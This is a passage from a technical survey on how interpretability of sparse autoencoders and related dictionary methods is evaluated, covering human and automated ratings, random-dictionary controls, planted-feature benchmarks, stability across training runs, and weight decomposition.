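Sparse vectors scored higher than dense ones in every comparison, but the scores for Faruqui's method differed widely between studies. It scored 71 per cent when Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 dimensions whose values varied most in each set of vectors. Subramanian and colleagues tested 300 of 1,000 dimensions drawn at random, which is a better guide to a typical atom, and the method scored 28 or 42 per cent. The vectors also differed in length, but the choice of dimensions probably explains much of the gap, since the dense vectors scored far lower in the random sample too.

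SPINE had an advantage because Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings using an automatic measure of how well an atom's top words go together, which is close to what the test measures, while they left Faruqui's method at its recommended settings. They also found that using 2,000 or more atoms made SPINE easier to read but much worse at tasks such as classifying news. In the extreme case, where each word has its own atom, the atoms would be perfectly readable but almost useless for such tasks.

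Dense vectors are also a weak baseline. Their axes are largely arbitrary, like the parts in any low-rank model, so there is little reason to expect a single dimension to mean anything. Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses new axes that make the components as statistically independent as possible, without adding dimensions. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), three annotators found these components more interpretable than the original word2vec dimensions. Some of the benefit of sparse dictionaries may therefore come just from choosing better axes.

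### Does a transparent model help people catch mistakes?

Knowing what the parts mean doesn't guarantee that people will use a model well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, examined this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which adds up weighted features as a linear classifier on sparse codes does. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. All versions made the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

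In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. Guessing a model's predictions is a direct test of what Lipton calls simulatability. However, the people who saw these weights followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model did, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

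The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the $350,000 weight corrected the mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before seeing the model, and those who saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a message pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference between transparent and opaque models. Better presentation can therefore prevent the harm when somebody already knows that a case is unusual, but it is less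 helpful to an overseer looking for failures that nobody has anticipated. Professional auditors might do better than these participants, who had only a short training phase, but that would have to be tested.

### Human ratings of a network's atoms

The atoms of a neural network are harder to judge than the words or house prices in these studies. They describe activations, so a reader has to infer their meaning from the text on which they are active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 atoms on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. One of them, Adam Jermyn, then rated a sample of atoms and neurons without knowing which were which.

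Jermyn scored 412 groups of examples from 162 atoms and neurons. The score reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the words the atom made more likely. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for atoms and 0 for neurons, which meant he could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

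The examples covered the whole range from weak to strong activation. This matters because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have just one if the rater sees only its strongest examples. Even for atoms, weak activations fitted the explanations less well than strong ones, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean the atoms are slightly wrong.

The study had only one rater, who also helped write it, but the gap in ratings is very large and the blinding should have limited any bias. The team also excluded 460 of the 4,096 atoms because they were never or almost never active. The ratings are strong evidence that most of the remaining atoms are easier to understand than neurons in this small network.

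### How automated scoring works

Rating atoms by hand is too slow for dictionaries with thousands or millions of them. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed using language models instead, initially to explain neurons. The method works as follows:

1. Find passages on which the atom is strongly active. Show some of them to a language model, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short explanation.
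2. Give only the explanation to a second model, along with new passages, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the atom's score.

A low score can result from a bad explanation rather than a bad atom. In an early test on Pythia-70M, GPT-4 described one atom as responding to the dollar sign, and the explanation scored 0.38. The atom was also active on the signs for pounds and euros, so "currency symbols" would probably have scored higher.

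On the same test, the atoms of a sparse autoencoder for a layer of neurons scored higher on average than single neurons or random directions in the layer's activations. The first 30 or so of 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest were not noticeably better than neurons, and neither were independent components. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huben and colleagues later confirmed the atoms' advantage over principal and independent components, especially in early layers.

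The choice of test passages can change the result. Suppose an atom's activations are 8, 4 and 6 on the three tokens of one passage and 0 on all three of another. A model that predicts 6 throughout the first passage and 0 throughout the second gets a correlation of 0.93 without predicting any of the differences within the first. Single channels in the activations passed between Pythia's layers often stayed high throughout a passage, such as one made up mostly of numbers. These channels scored as well as the atoms when the test mixed strongly active passages with random ones. When researchers scored the two kinds of passage separately, the atoms did better on both.

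A newer version of the score uses an easier task, similar to the one in O'Neill and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison. In this version, described in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the language model predicts only whether the atom is active anywhere in each new passage, and the score is the share of correct answers. For *C²R* (2026), three people did the same task for 30 atoms from Gemma-2-2B, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3 per cent of the time, and the correlation between the human and automated scores was 0.74. A language model is therefore a reasonable substitute for people on this narrow task, though it might do worse on unusual atoms, which a study of only 30 could miss.

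Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the original score to images. They divide each image into patches, which one model captions, and a second model uses the captions to explain the atom. They checked the score in a user study and warn that patch size strongly affects the quality of the explanations. The second model does not receive the image, so an atom for a texture that the captions don't mention would score badly even if a person could recognise it at once. Across many autoencoders, common measures such as reconstruction error, sparsity and the overlap between atoms did not correlate with this score or with one another, so, as with topic models, a good fit did not predict readability.

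### What an atom does once it is active

An automated score measures how well a description predicts when an atom is active. How the network uses the atom depends on the later weights, which are not used in training the autoencoder. An atom could match a pattern in the text perfectly and still have no effect on later layers. Bricken and colleagues therefore list an understandable effect on later layers as a separate requirement.

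One of their atoms is active mainly on the word "the" in mathematical writing. That description of its input is correct, but it leaves out the atom's effect, which is to make words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. Two other atoms are active on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One responds to letters and the other to digits, and they mostly make the same tokens more likely. But the digit atom raises the probability of further digits much less, because the model's vocabulary joins neighbouring digits into one token. A reader who knew only when the digit atom was active would be unlikely to guess this difference.

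Bricken and colleagues also tested whether explanations of atoms predicted their effects as well as their inputs. They gave Claude an atom's explanation and asked whether the atom would make a particular token more likely. Half of the tokens were among those the atom promoted most and the rest were random. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for atoms and 58 per cent for neurons, against 50 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that the explanations capture part of the atoms' function, but they leave a lot out. A one-layer model is also a favourable case because its atoms affect the output almost directly. In a deep network, many layers may process an atom's signal before it reaches the output.

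### Comparing atoms with human annotations

Another approach is to compare the atoms with labels that people have already written, rather than recruit new participants to judge them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained autoencoders on the activations of two vision networks. They compared the atoms with annotations of birds in the CUB dataset, such as "spotted breast", and of objects in the COCO dataset, such as "umbrella".

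Because one concept may be split across several atoms, the method picks up to three atoms per concept. It first chooses the atom that best matches the images with the concept, then adds atoms that match the images not yet covered. It counts the concept as present if any chosen atom is active. Suppose 10 of 100 birds have a spotted breast, and one atom is active only on six of them while another is active only on the other four. The first atom alone has an F1 score of 0.75, and the two together score 1.

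The rule used by Klotz and colleagues works for concepts that divide into subtypes, but not for concepts that combine others. They give the example of a striped belly represented by one atom for stripes and one for bellies. Their rule would also count a plain belly or a striped wing as a striped belly.

An atom could also match a concept because it responds to something that often appears with it, such as a background typical of one species. The team therefore used an image generator to change a single attribute, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the matched atoms switched on or off accordingly. Unlike several existing measures, both this test and the matching score clearly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

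On the bird photographs, every autoencoder matched the annotations much less well than probes did. The probes had the advantage of being trained on those annotations, but the gap still means that much of the information in the activations was not available from a few atoms. For one common type of autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest weights, the matches improved up to 2,048 atoms, but the response to edited images peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate dictionary sizes. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 atoms, so the advice may not apply to the far larger ones used for language models. An atom that clearly represented a visual pattern would also get no credit if no annotator had listed that pattern.

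### From one atom to a whole decision

Most of these tests cover one atom at a time, but a network's decision usually depends on many. If a decision depends on ten atoms and each label has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, all ten are right only about 35 per cent of the time. Even with perfect labels, a reader still has to combine the weights. In the apartment experiments, the features were as plain as "distance from the subway", yet people who saw all eight weights predicted the model's output less accurately than any other group, including those who saw no weights.

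Chang and colleagues also tested several topics at once. Workers read a document's title and opening sentences, then tried to pick which of four topics the model had not assigned to it. They did well on an article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and badly on one called "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. This tests whether a list of topics suits a document, but not whether people can predict what a model will do with it.

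In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) came closer to a realistic investigation. They asked five PhD students who study interpretability or explainability to explore a network that sorts news articles into four subjects. The autoencoder had 6,144 atoms, with eight active at each token, so a 50-token article had 400 active weights. For each atom, the students could see examples and how often the network made mistakes when the atom was active.

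The students generally liked the tool, but some doubted the quality of the atoms, partly because they could not always reproduce an atom's behaviour with their own test sentences. Copying a short example into the tool could give different activations, because words elsewhere in the original article had influenced the atom. The examples were also sometimes too short to tell whether the network had made a mistake or the article's official label was wrong. The tool was built to examine atoms individually, but most students wanted to see all the atoms active on a text together, and one wanted to find groups of atoms that coincide with the network's errors.

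## Experiments with known answers and random controls

An atom can have a clear label without corresponding to anything the network uses. To check for this, researchers can build artificial data from features they chose, fit a dictionary to the data and see whether its atoms match the features. They can also replace part of a real experiment with random numbers and see whether the scores fall. A score that stays high when the atoms or the network are random is weak evidence that a dictionary has found real features.

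### Planting known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used both designs. For the first, they drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of these. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 atoms and about 20 active at a time, so the settings matched the truth. They counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1.)

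The four kinds differ in how they keep codes sparse. TopK keeps the 20 largest weights for every input. BatchTopK keeps the largest weights across a whole batch of inputs, so 20 is only the average. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the first atoms must reconstruct the input without the rest.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three methods recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues then made the frequencies uneven, as they seem to be in language models, so that the most common features were active in about 6 per cent of examples and the rarest in about 3 per million. With these frequencies, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. All four explained about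 71 per cent of the variance.

A dictionary can reconstruct inputs this well with the wrong atoms because it contains so many. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random atoms typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given input. That atom alone accounts for about 12 per cent of the input's squared length, and 20 well-chosen atoms account for much more.

Uneven frequencies also favour common features, because missing a feature causes error only when that feature is active. If two features are equally strong, missing one that is active in 6 per cent of examples causes 6,000 times as much total error as missing one that is active in 1 example in 100,000. With this experiment's frequencies, the most common 9 per cent of features produce about 59 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent produce nearly 99 per cent. A dictionary that finds only these common features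 can reconstruct most inputs well and still miss the rare behaviour that worries an overseer.

TopK's near-perfect score with equal frequencies shows that the features could be recovered from the data, even though the other three designs failed to do so. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. But TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its partly random versions also scored close to the trained one.

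The planted features were independent, unlike those of real text. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. But their test may be harder than the real task in another way, because more features were active relative to the number of dimensions. About 20 were active in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, whereas their dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B used 160 atoms at a time in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. Nobody knows how many true features are active in Gemma, so it is hard to tell how well the recovery rates apply to it.

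*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It includes correlated features and hierarchies, in which some features occur only together with a more general one. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it with 20 active atoms, TopK's average best match with the true features was 0.64. The other designs' averages were between 0.31 and 0.44, even though they explained 77 to 84 per cent of the variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Its data are constructed as sums of fixed directions, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. Even a method that succeeds could fail there, because a language model's activations may not have this form.

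Sometimes a wrong dictionary scores better on the training objective than the right one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, considered data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, for which the right dictionary has two atoms. Over a wide range of penalties, a random dictionary with 1,000 atoms achieved a lower total of reconstruction error and L1 penalty than the best dictionary with two, so better optimisation would not help.

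Experiments with known answers can also reveal bad measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an oracle, a perfect dictionary with 4,096 of the true directions from *SynthSAEBench* and their exact strengths on every input. One standard measure, which some comparisons of dictionaries have relied on, scores how cleanly removing a few atoms deletes a concept. Shi and colleagues report that this measure ranked the oracle below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

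### Partly random dictionaries

For their second design, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, but kept part of each one at or near its random starting values. There were three versions:

- Frozen decoder: the atoms stay random, and the encoder learns when to use each one.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
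- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights, which largely determine which inputs activate each atom, stay random. The thresholds and the atoms themselves are learned.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from an ordinary training run. After 5 per cent of the training steps, when most of its atoms had barely moved, the dictionary explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end.

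The team compared these dictionaries with fully trained ones on reconstruction, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the one or few atoms whose activity best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a simple classifier on that activity. Causal editing tries to change the model's answers about one attribute of a thing without changing its answers about others. Researchers might replace some of the weights in the code for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active atoms at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing.

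| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results by comparing the best control on each test with the trained dictionary. The control scored 0.87 against the dictionary's 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These scores come from different controls, and no single control matched the trained dictionary on every test. Across both models and all the controls, trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-atom probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. At the other two layers tested, all the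 editing scores were close to 0.5, so the editing test barely distinguished between dictionaries there.

The controls were also only partly random. A soft-frozen atom can be 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction learned in training. Its cosine similarity with a true feature can therefore reach about 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum weight on the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the maximum weight on the learned direction from 0.6 to 0.31, but the editing score stayed high, falling from 0.73 to 0.68.

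The frozen decoder's results on probing and interpretability are weaker evidence than they seem, because both tests depend only on when an atom is active, which the trained encoder determines. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for these tests, and it did worse. Only about 30 per cent of its atoms scored above 0.7 for interpretability, and its probing score was 0.64. That is still well above guessing, even though the encoder's weights were random. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of atoms, some will match almost any concept by chance.

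The results are good evidence that a high score on these tests doesn't prove the atoms are right, but they don't show that trained atoms are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a criticism of current evaluations, and recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of dictionary run the same three controls.

Random directions can mislead people too. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who showed annotators sets of sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates or random directions in the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single coordinates and 82 per cent of those for random directions, but in only 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The sentences at one end of any direction tend to resemble each other, so finding a pattern in them is weak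 evidence that the network uses the direction.

### Tests on which random dictionaries do worse

Makelov and colleagues tested dictionaries on sentences that GPT-2 completes with "John" or "Mary". In each sentence, one of the two gives something to the other, and the known circuit uses the two names and their order. They built a reference dictionary by averaging the activations over all sentences with a given name or order and subtracting the overall average. Swapping one of these averages for another usually changed the model's answer as intended. More than 80 per cent of the time, the model gave the same answer as when the whole activation was replaced with one from a sentence with the desired name or order.

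The team then tried the same edits with sparse autoencoders. For each sentence, a search removed or added a few atoms to bring the activation as close as possible to the desired one. With dictionaries trained on sentences of this kind, up to six such edits could change the order and, to a small extent, the name that completes the sentence. Dictionaries whose atoms stayed at their random starting values did much worse. This control resembles the frozen decoder of Korznikov and colleagues, so a demanding enough test can detect whether the atoms have been learned.

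However, the random atoms did about as well as dictionaries trained on general web text, which often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect. People auditing a language model would normally use general-purpose dictionaries, because they don't know beforehand which task matters. Makelov and colleagues hadn't tuned their dictionaries thoroughly, and better ones might have outperformed the random atoms.

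The researchers also found that strong features can hide weaker ones. At one point in the circuit, the activations contained both names and the network used both, but the dictionaries had atoms for many individual names as the recipient and few for the same names as the giver. The directions for the recipient were slightly longer. When the researchers shrank them, the dictionaries learned more atoms for the giver.

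*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer result in favour of training, though on a different problem. The task was to find the same item in two notations, such as one mathematical problem written for two proof checkers. The researchers ran each statement through Gemma-2-9B, averaged its sparse codes and ranked the candidates by the similarity of their codes. They made rare atoms count for more by multiplying each atom's weight by log(N/(1 + n)), where n is the number of the N items on which the atom is active. With 1,000 items, an atom active on 9 gets a factor of 4.6, and one active on 499 gets 0.7.

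The score in the table is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so it is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The random dictionary had the same number of atoms, sparsity and rarity weighting as the trained one.

| Matching task | Random dictionary | Trained dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean 4 to Isabelle (proof checkers) | 0.865 | 0.961 |
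| Lean 4 to HOL Light (proof checkers) | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath (proof checkers) | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.533 | 0.754 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.788 | 0.886 |

The trained dictionary scored highest on every task, with the largest lead where the two notations look least alike. Without the rarity weighting, it scored 0.493 on HOL Light, below the 0.539 for raw activations. Because matching uses only the codes, the result shows that the encoder learns something useful in training about when atoms should be active, but it does not test whether the atoms point in the directions that the network uses.

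### Dictionaries for random networks

Another control randomises the network and trains the dictionary normally. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this for Pythia models of many sizes, randomising the weights in several ways. In many settings, dictionaries for the randomised models scored about as well on reconstruction and automated interpretability as those for trained models.

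A network with random weights still passes on information about the words it receives, so a dictionary can find atoms that respond to particular words. Such atoms are easy to describe and reflect real patterns in the activations, but they don't show what a trained network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine baseline and measuring how abstract the features are.

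Random networks do much worse when the test requires knowledge that only a trained network has. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer that learned chess from lists of moves. The moves determine where each piece is, so the correct answer is known at every point. The first measure below is how well single atoms classify properties of the board, and the second is how well the atoms can reconstruct the whole board.

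| Method | Single properties | Whole board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionary, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dictionaries found some of what the network had learned but, as with the bird photographs, missed much of what the probes found. Karvonen and colleagues also found that counting pieces still on their starting squares inflated the scores. Leaving these pieces out reduced the first layer's whole-board score from 0.52 to 0.01.

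### Different atoms from different runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that training runs with different random starting values often produce different atoms, so the data don't fully determine them. In dictionaries with about 131,000 atoms for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the atoms were shared between runs. They therefore regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

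Agreement between dictionaries varies a lot. Shi and colleagues mention two GPT-2 dictionaries with 3,072 atoms, where 94 per cent of the atoms in one had a close match in the other. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries, but another group found the reverse in its own settings.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual atoms reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 atoms, on the same GPT-2 activations, and counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of the atoms reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

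Removing the stable atoms harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable atoms were active less than half as often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to predict an atom's stability from six simple statistics, which could save researchers from training dozens of dictionaries for every model.

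Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable atoms are different descriptions of the same thing, because the unstable atoms in different runs spanned similar low-dimensional spaces even though their individual directions differed. To test this, they planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is the same rotation ambiguity that low-rank models have, occurring within a sparse dictionary. The experiment shows that the ambiguity can produce unstable atoms, but not that it explains all of them in real models.

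Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones. When the team fitted dictionaries to a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable atoms disappeared, even though automated interpretability scores could still be high. Stability is therefore a useful additional check, but an atom that reappears in every run could still be wrong, because an objective that favours a mistake can produce it each time.

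### Archetypal dictionaries

In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed reducing instability by requiring each atom to be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In practice, these points are the centres of clusters found by k-means. Each atom must therefore lie within the region the centres enclose, which leaves it less freedom to differ between runs. A relaxed version allows atoms to lie slightly outside this region.

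Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the reported stability came from the starting point. In the original experiments, every run used the same cluster centres as its initial atoms, so the distance between runs was zero before training and stayed small. When they used different random starts on Pythia-160M, the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between matching atoms fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For an ordinary TopK dictionary, it fell to 0.17.

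They also gave ordinary dictionaries the shared starting point. The table shows the distance between runs and the share of variance explained for Pythia-160M.

| Dictionary | Distance between runs | Explained variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, random start | 0.200 | 0.94 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.112 | 0.91 |

The ordinary dictionary with a shared starting point was more stable and more accurate than the archetypal one. This is strong evidence that the archetypal constraint did not cause the stability in these experiments, though Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of one language model and one class of images, and did not tune the settings. They leave open whether archetypal atoms have other benefits, such as being easier to visualise.

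Their paper identifies a second problem with measuring stability. If activations lie far from zero, all the atoms near them point in roughly the same direction, whatever they represent. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. For Pythia-160M, subtracting the mean activation reduced the average cosine similarity between cluster centres from 0.36 to almost zero.

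Brzozowski and Chung propose an alternative fix in *Aligned Training* (2026). They hold the inner product between each atom and its encoder weights at 1, and report that dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 atoms then agree more closely between runs.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

All these methods decompose a network's activations. Lucius Bushnaq, who had argued in his debate with Segerie that researchers were looking at the wrong units, has since worked with Dan Braun and others on decomposing the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method for splitting the weights into simple components that add up to the originals, with only a few needed for any one input.

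A simple component is one of low rank. A rank-one component reads the input along a single direction and writes along a single direction. Take a layer that copies two inputs unchanged. Its weight matrix can be written as the sum of two rank-one matrices in many ways, including

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

and

[1 0; 0 1] = ½[1 1; 1 1] + ½[1 −1; −1 1],

where semicolons separate the rows. In the first version, each component copies one input. In the second, one component handles the average of the inputs and the other handles their difference. If only one input is active at a time, the first version needs one component per input and the second always needs both, so the third condition selects the first version. Sparsity resolves the rotation ambiguity here as it does in dictionary learning.

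Shi and colleagues report that the method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some with features in superposition and some with mechanisms spread across layers. One toy network had to compute more functions than it had neurons, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation. The method was supposed to find a separate component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons.

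Researchers disagree about what this toy network does. Braun and colleagues suspected that it might depend less on sparse inputs than true computation in superposition would. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that the network probably does not compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for networks trained with a loss that penalises large errors more heavily. A toy network is a good test only if researchers know its mechanism, and they can be mistaken about it even when the network is this small.

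A later version, stochastic parameter decomposition, needs less computation and uses only rank-one components, so researchers have to group the components when a mechanism needs several of them. In the toy tests, they knew which components belonged together, but nobody would know this for a language model.

The newest version, from 2026, decomposed a language model with four layers and about 67 million parameters. It split 28 million of these parameters into 38,912 rank-one components, of which about 6,500 to 7,000 were in use. This number hardly changed when the researchers allowed half as many components or four times as many. In transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a layer's computation, the number of atoms in use grew with the size of the dictionary. The steady count is encouraging because it suggests that the number of components depends more on the network than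 on the researchers' settings.

But a count can be stable even if the components are wrong, and the researchers could not check the components as they had in the toy networks, because nobody knows this model's true mechanisms. They could still test the decomposition another way. If it is right, removing any combination of components marked as unimportant for an input should leave the output nearly unchanged. They searched for exceptions and, after 320 steps, found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically.

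## Dictionaries applied to working language models

Researchers can evaluate a dictionary for a working language model by testing whether it helps people predict or change what the model does, and whether a simpler method helps as much. They cannot compare the dictionary's atoms with the model's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. The usual baseline is the difference in means. Researchers average the model's activations over texts that have some property, subtract the average over texts that lack it, and use the result as a direction in activation space. The calculation is simple, but it requires labelled examples, which dictionary learning does not need.

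### Putting the reconstruction back into the network

The replacement test measures how much of the information that a network uses survives in the reconstruction. Researchers run the network on ordinary text, replace the activation a at one layer with the reconstruction â, let the remaining layers run, and see how much worse the network predicts the next token. They often report the share of the loss recovered,

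(L₀ − L₁)/(L₀ − L),

where L is the network's normal loss, L₁ the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ the loss when zeros replace the activation. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.2 and 10. The share is 97.5 per cent, which sounds nearly perfect. But zeroing a whole layer can ruin a network, so even a mediocre reconstruction may get a high share. An increase of 0.2 in the loss means that the network's typical probability for the correct token falls by about 18 per cent.

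OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million atoms for GPT-4 and measures its error in a more informative unit, training computation. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation. The dictionary therefore left out much of the improvement that came from the extra computation.

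That part is the error, e = a − â. Researchers who edit a model usually add the error back, so that the reconstruction does no damage of its own. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the standard recipe, which is to compute the code, set one atom's weight zⱼ to a chosen value α, rebuild the activation from the edited code and add e. Because the rebuilding step is linear, everything else cancels and the result is

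a + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ.

Raising an atom's weight from 2 to 10 adds eight times that atom to the original activation. With no edit, the activation is unchanged, however bad the dictionary's reconstruction is. Successful steering is therefore evidence about the edited atom, not about whether the rest of the dictionary is right.

Researchers cannot tell from the size of the reconstruction error whether it is harmless noise or contains information an overseer is looking for. They can test this for a particular concept by training one probe on the original activations and another on the reconstructions, then comparing the two, as a team at Google DeepMind did for harmful requests.

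### Detecting concepts with atoms

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 data sets of texts labelled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained classifiers to predict the answer from Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token. For the dictionary probe, they chose the 16 or 128 atoms whose average weights differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those atoms' weights. They compared this probe with logistic regression on the raw activations, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network.

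When a researcher tries many classifiers and reports the best test score, some will look good by luck. To avoid this, the team used validation data to choose the best method for each data set, then scored only that method on the test data. They ran this procedure both with and without dictionary probes among the options. When training data were plentiful and balanced, the procedure chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and these choices slightly lowered the average score.

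Kantamneni and colleagues expected dictionaries to help in harder conditions, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful atoms is less able to fit noise. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, and randomly flipped up to half the training labels. The dictionary probes gave no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions. They also generalised worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts.

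For example, one atom had the description "mentions of living rooms" and picked out English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random "yes" example higher than a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations its AUC was 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Someone who tested the description only on English text would have missed this.

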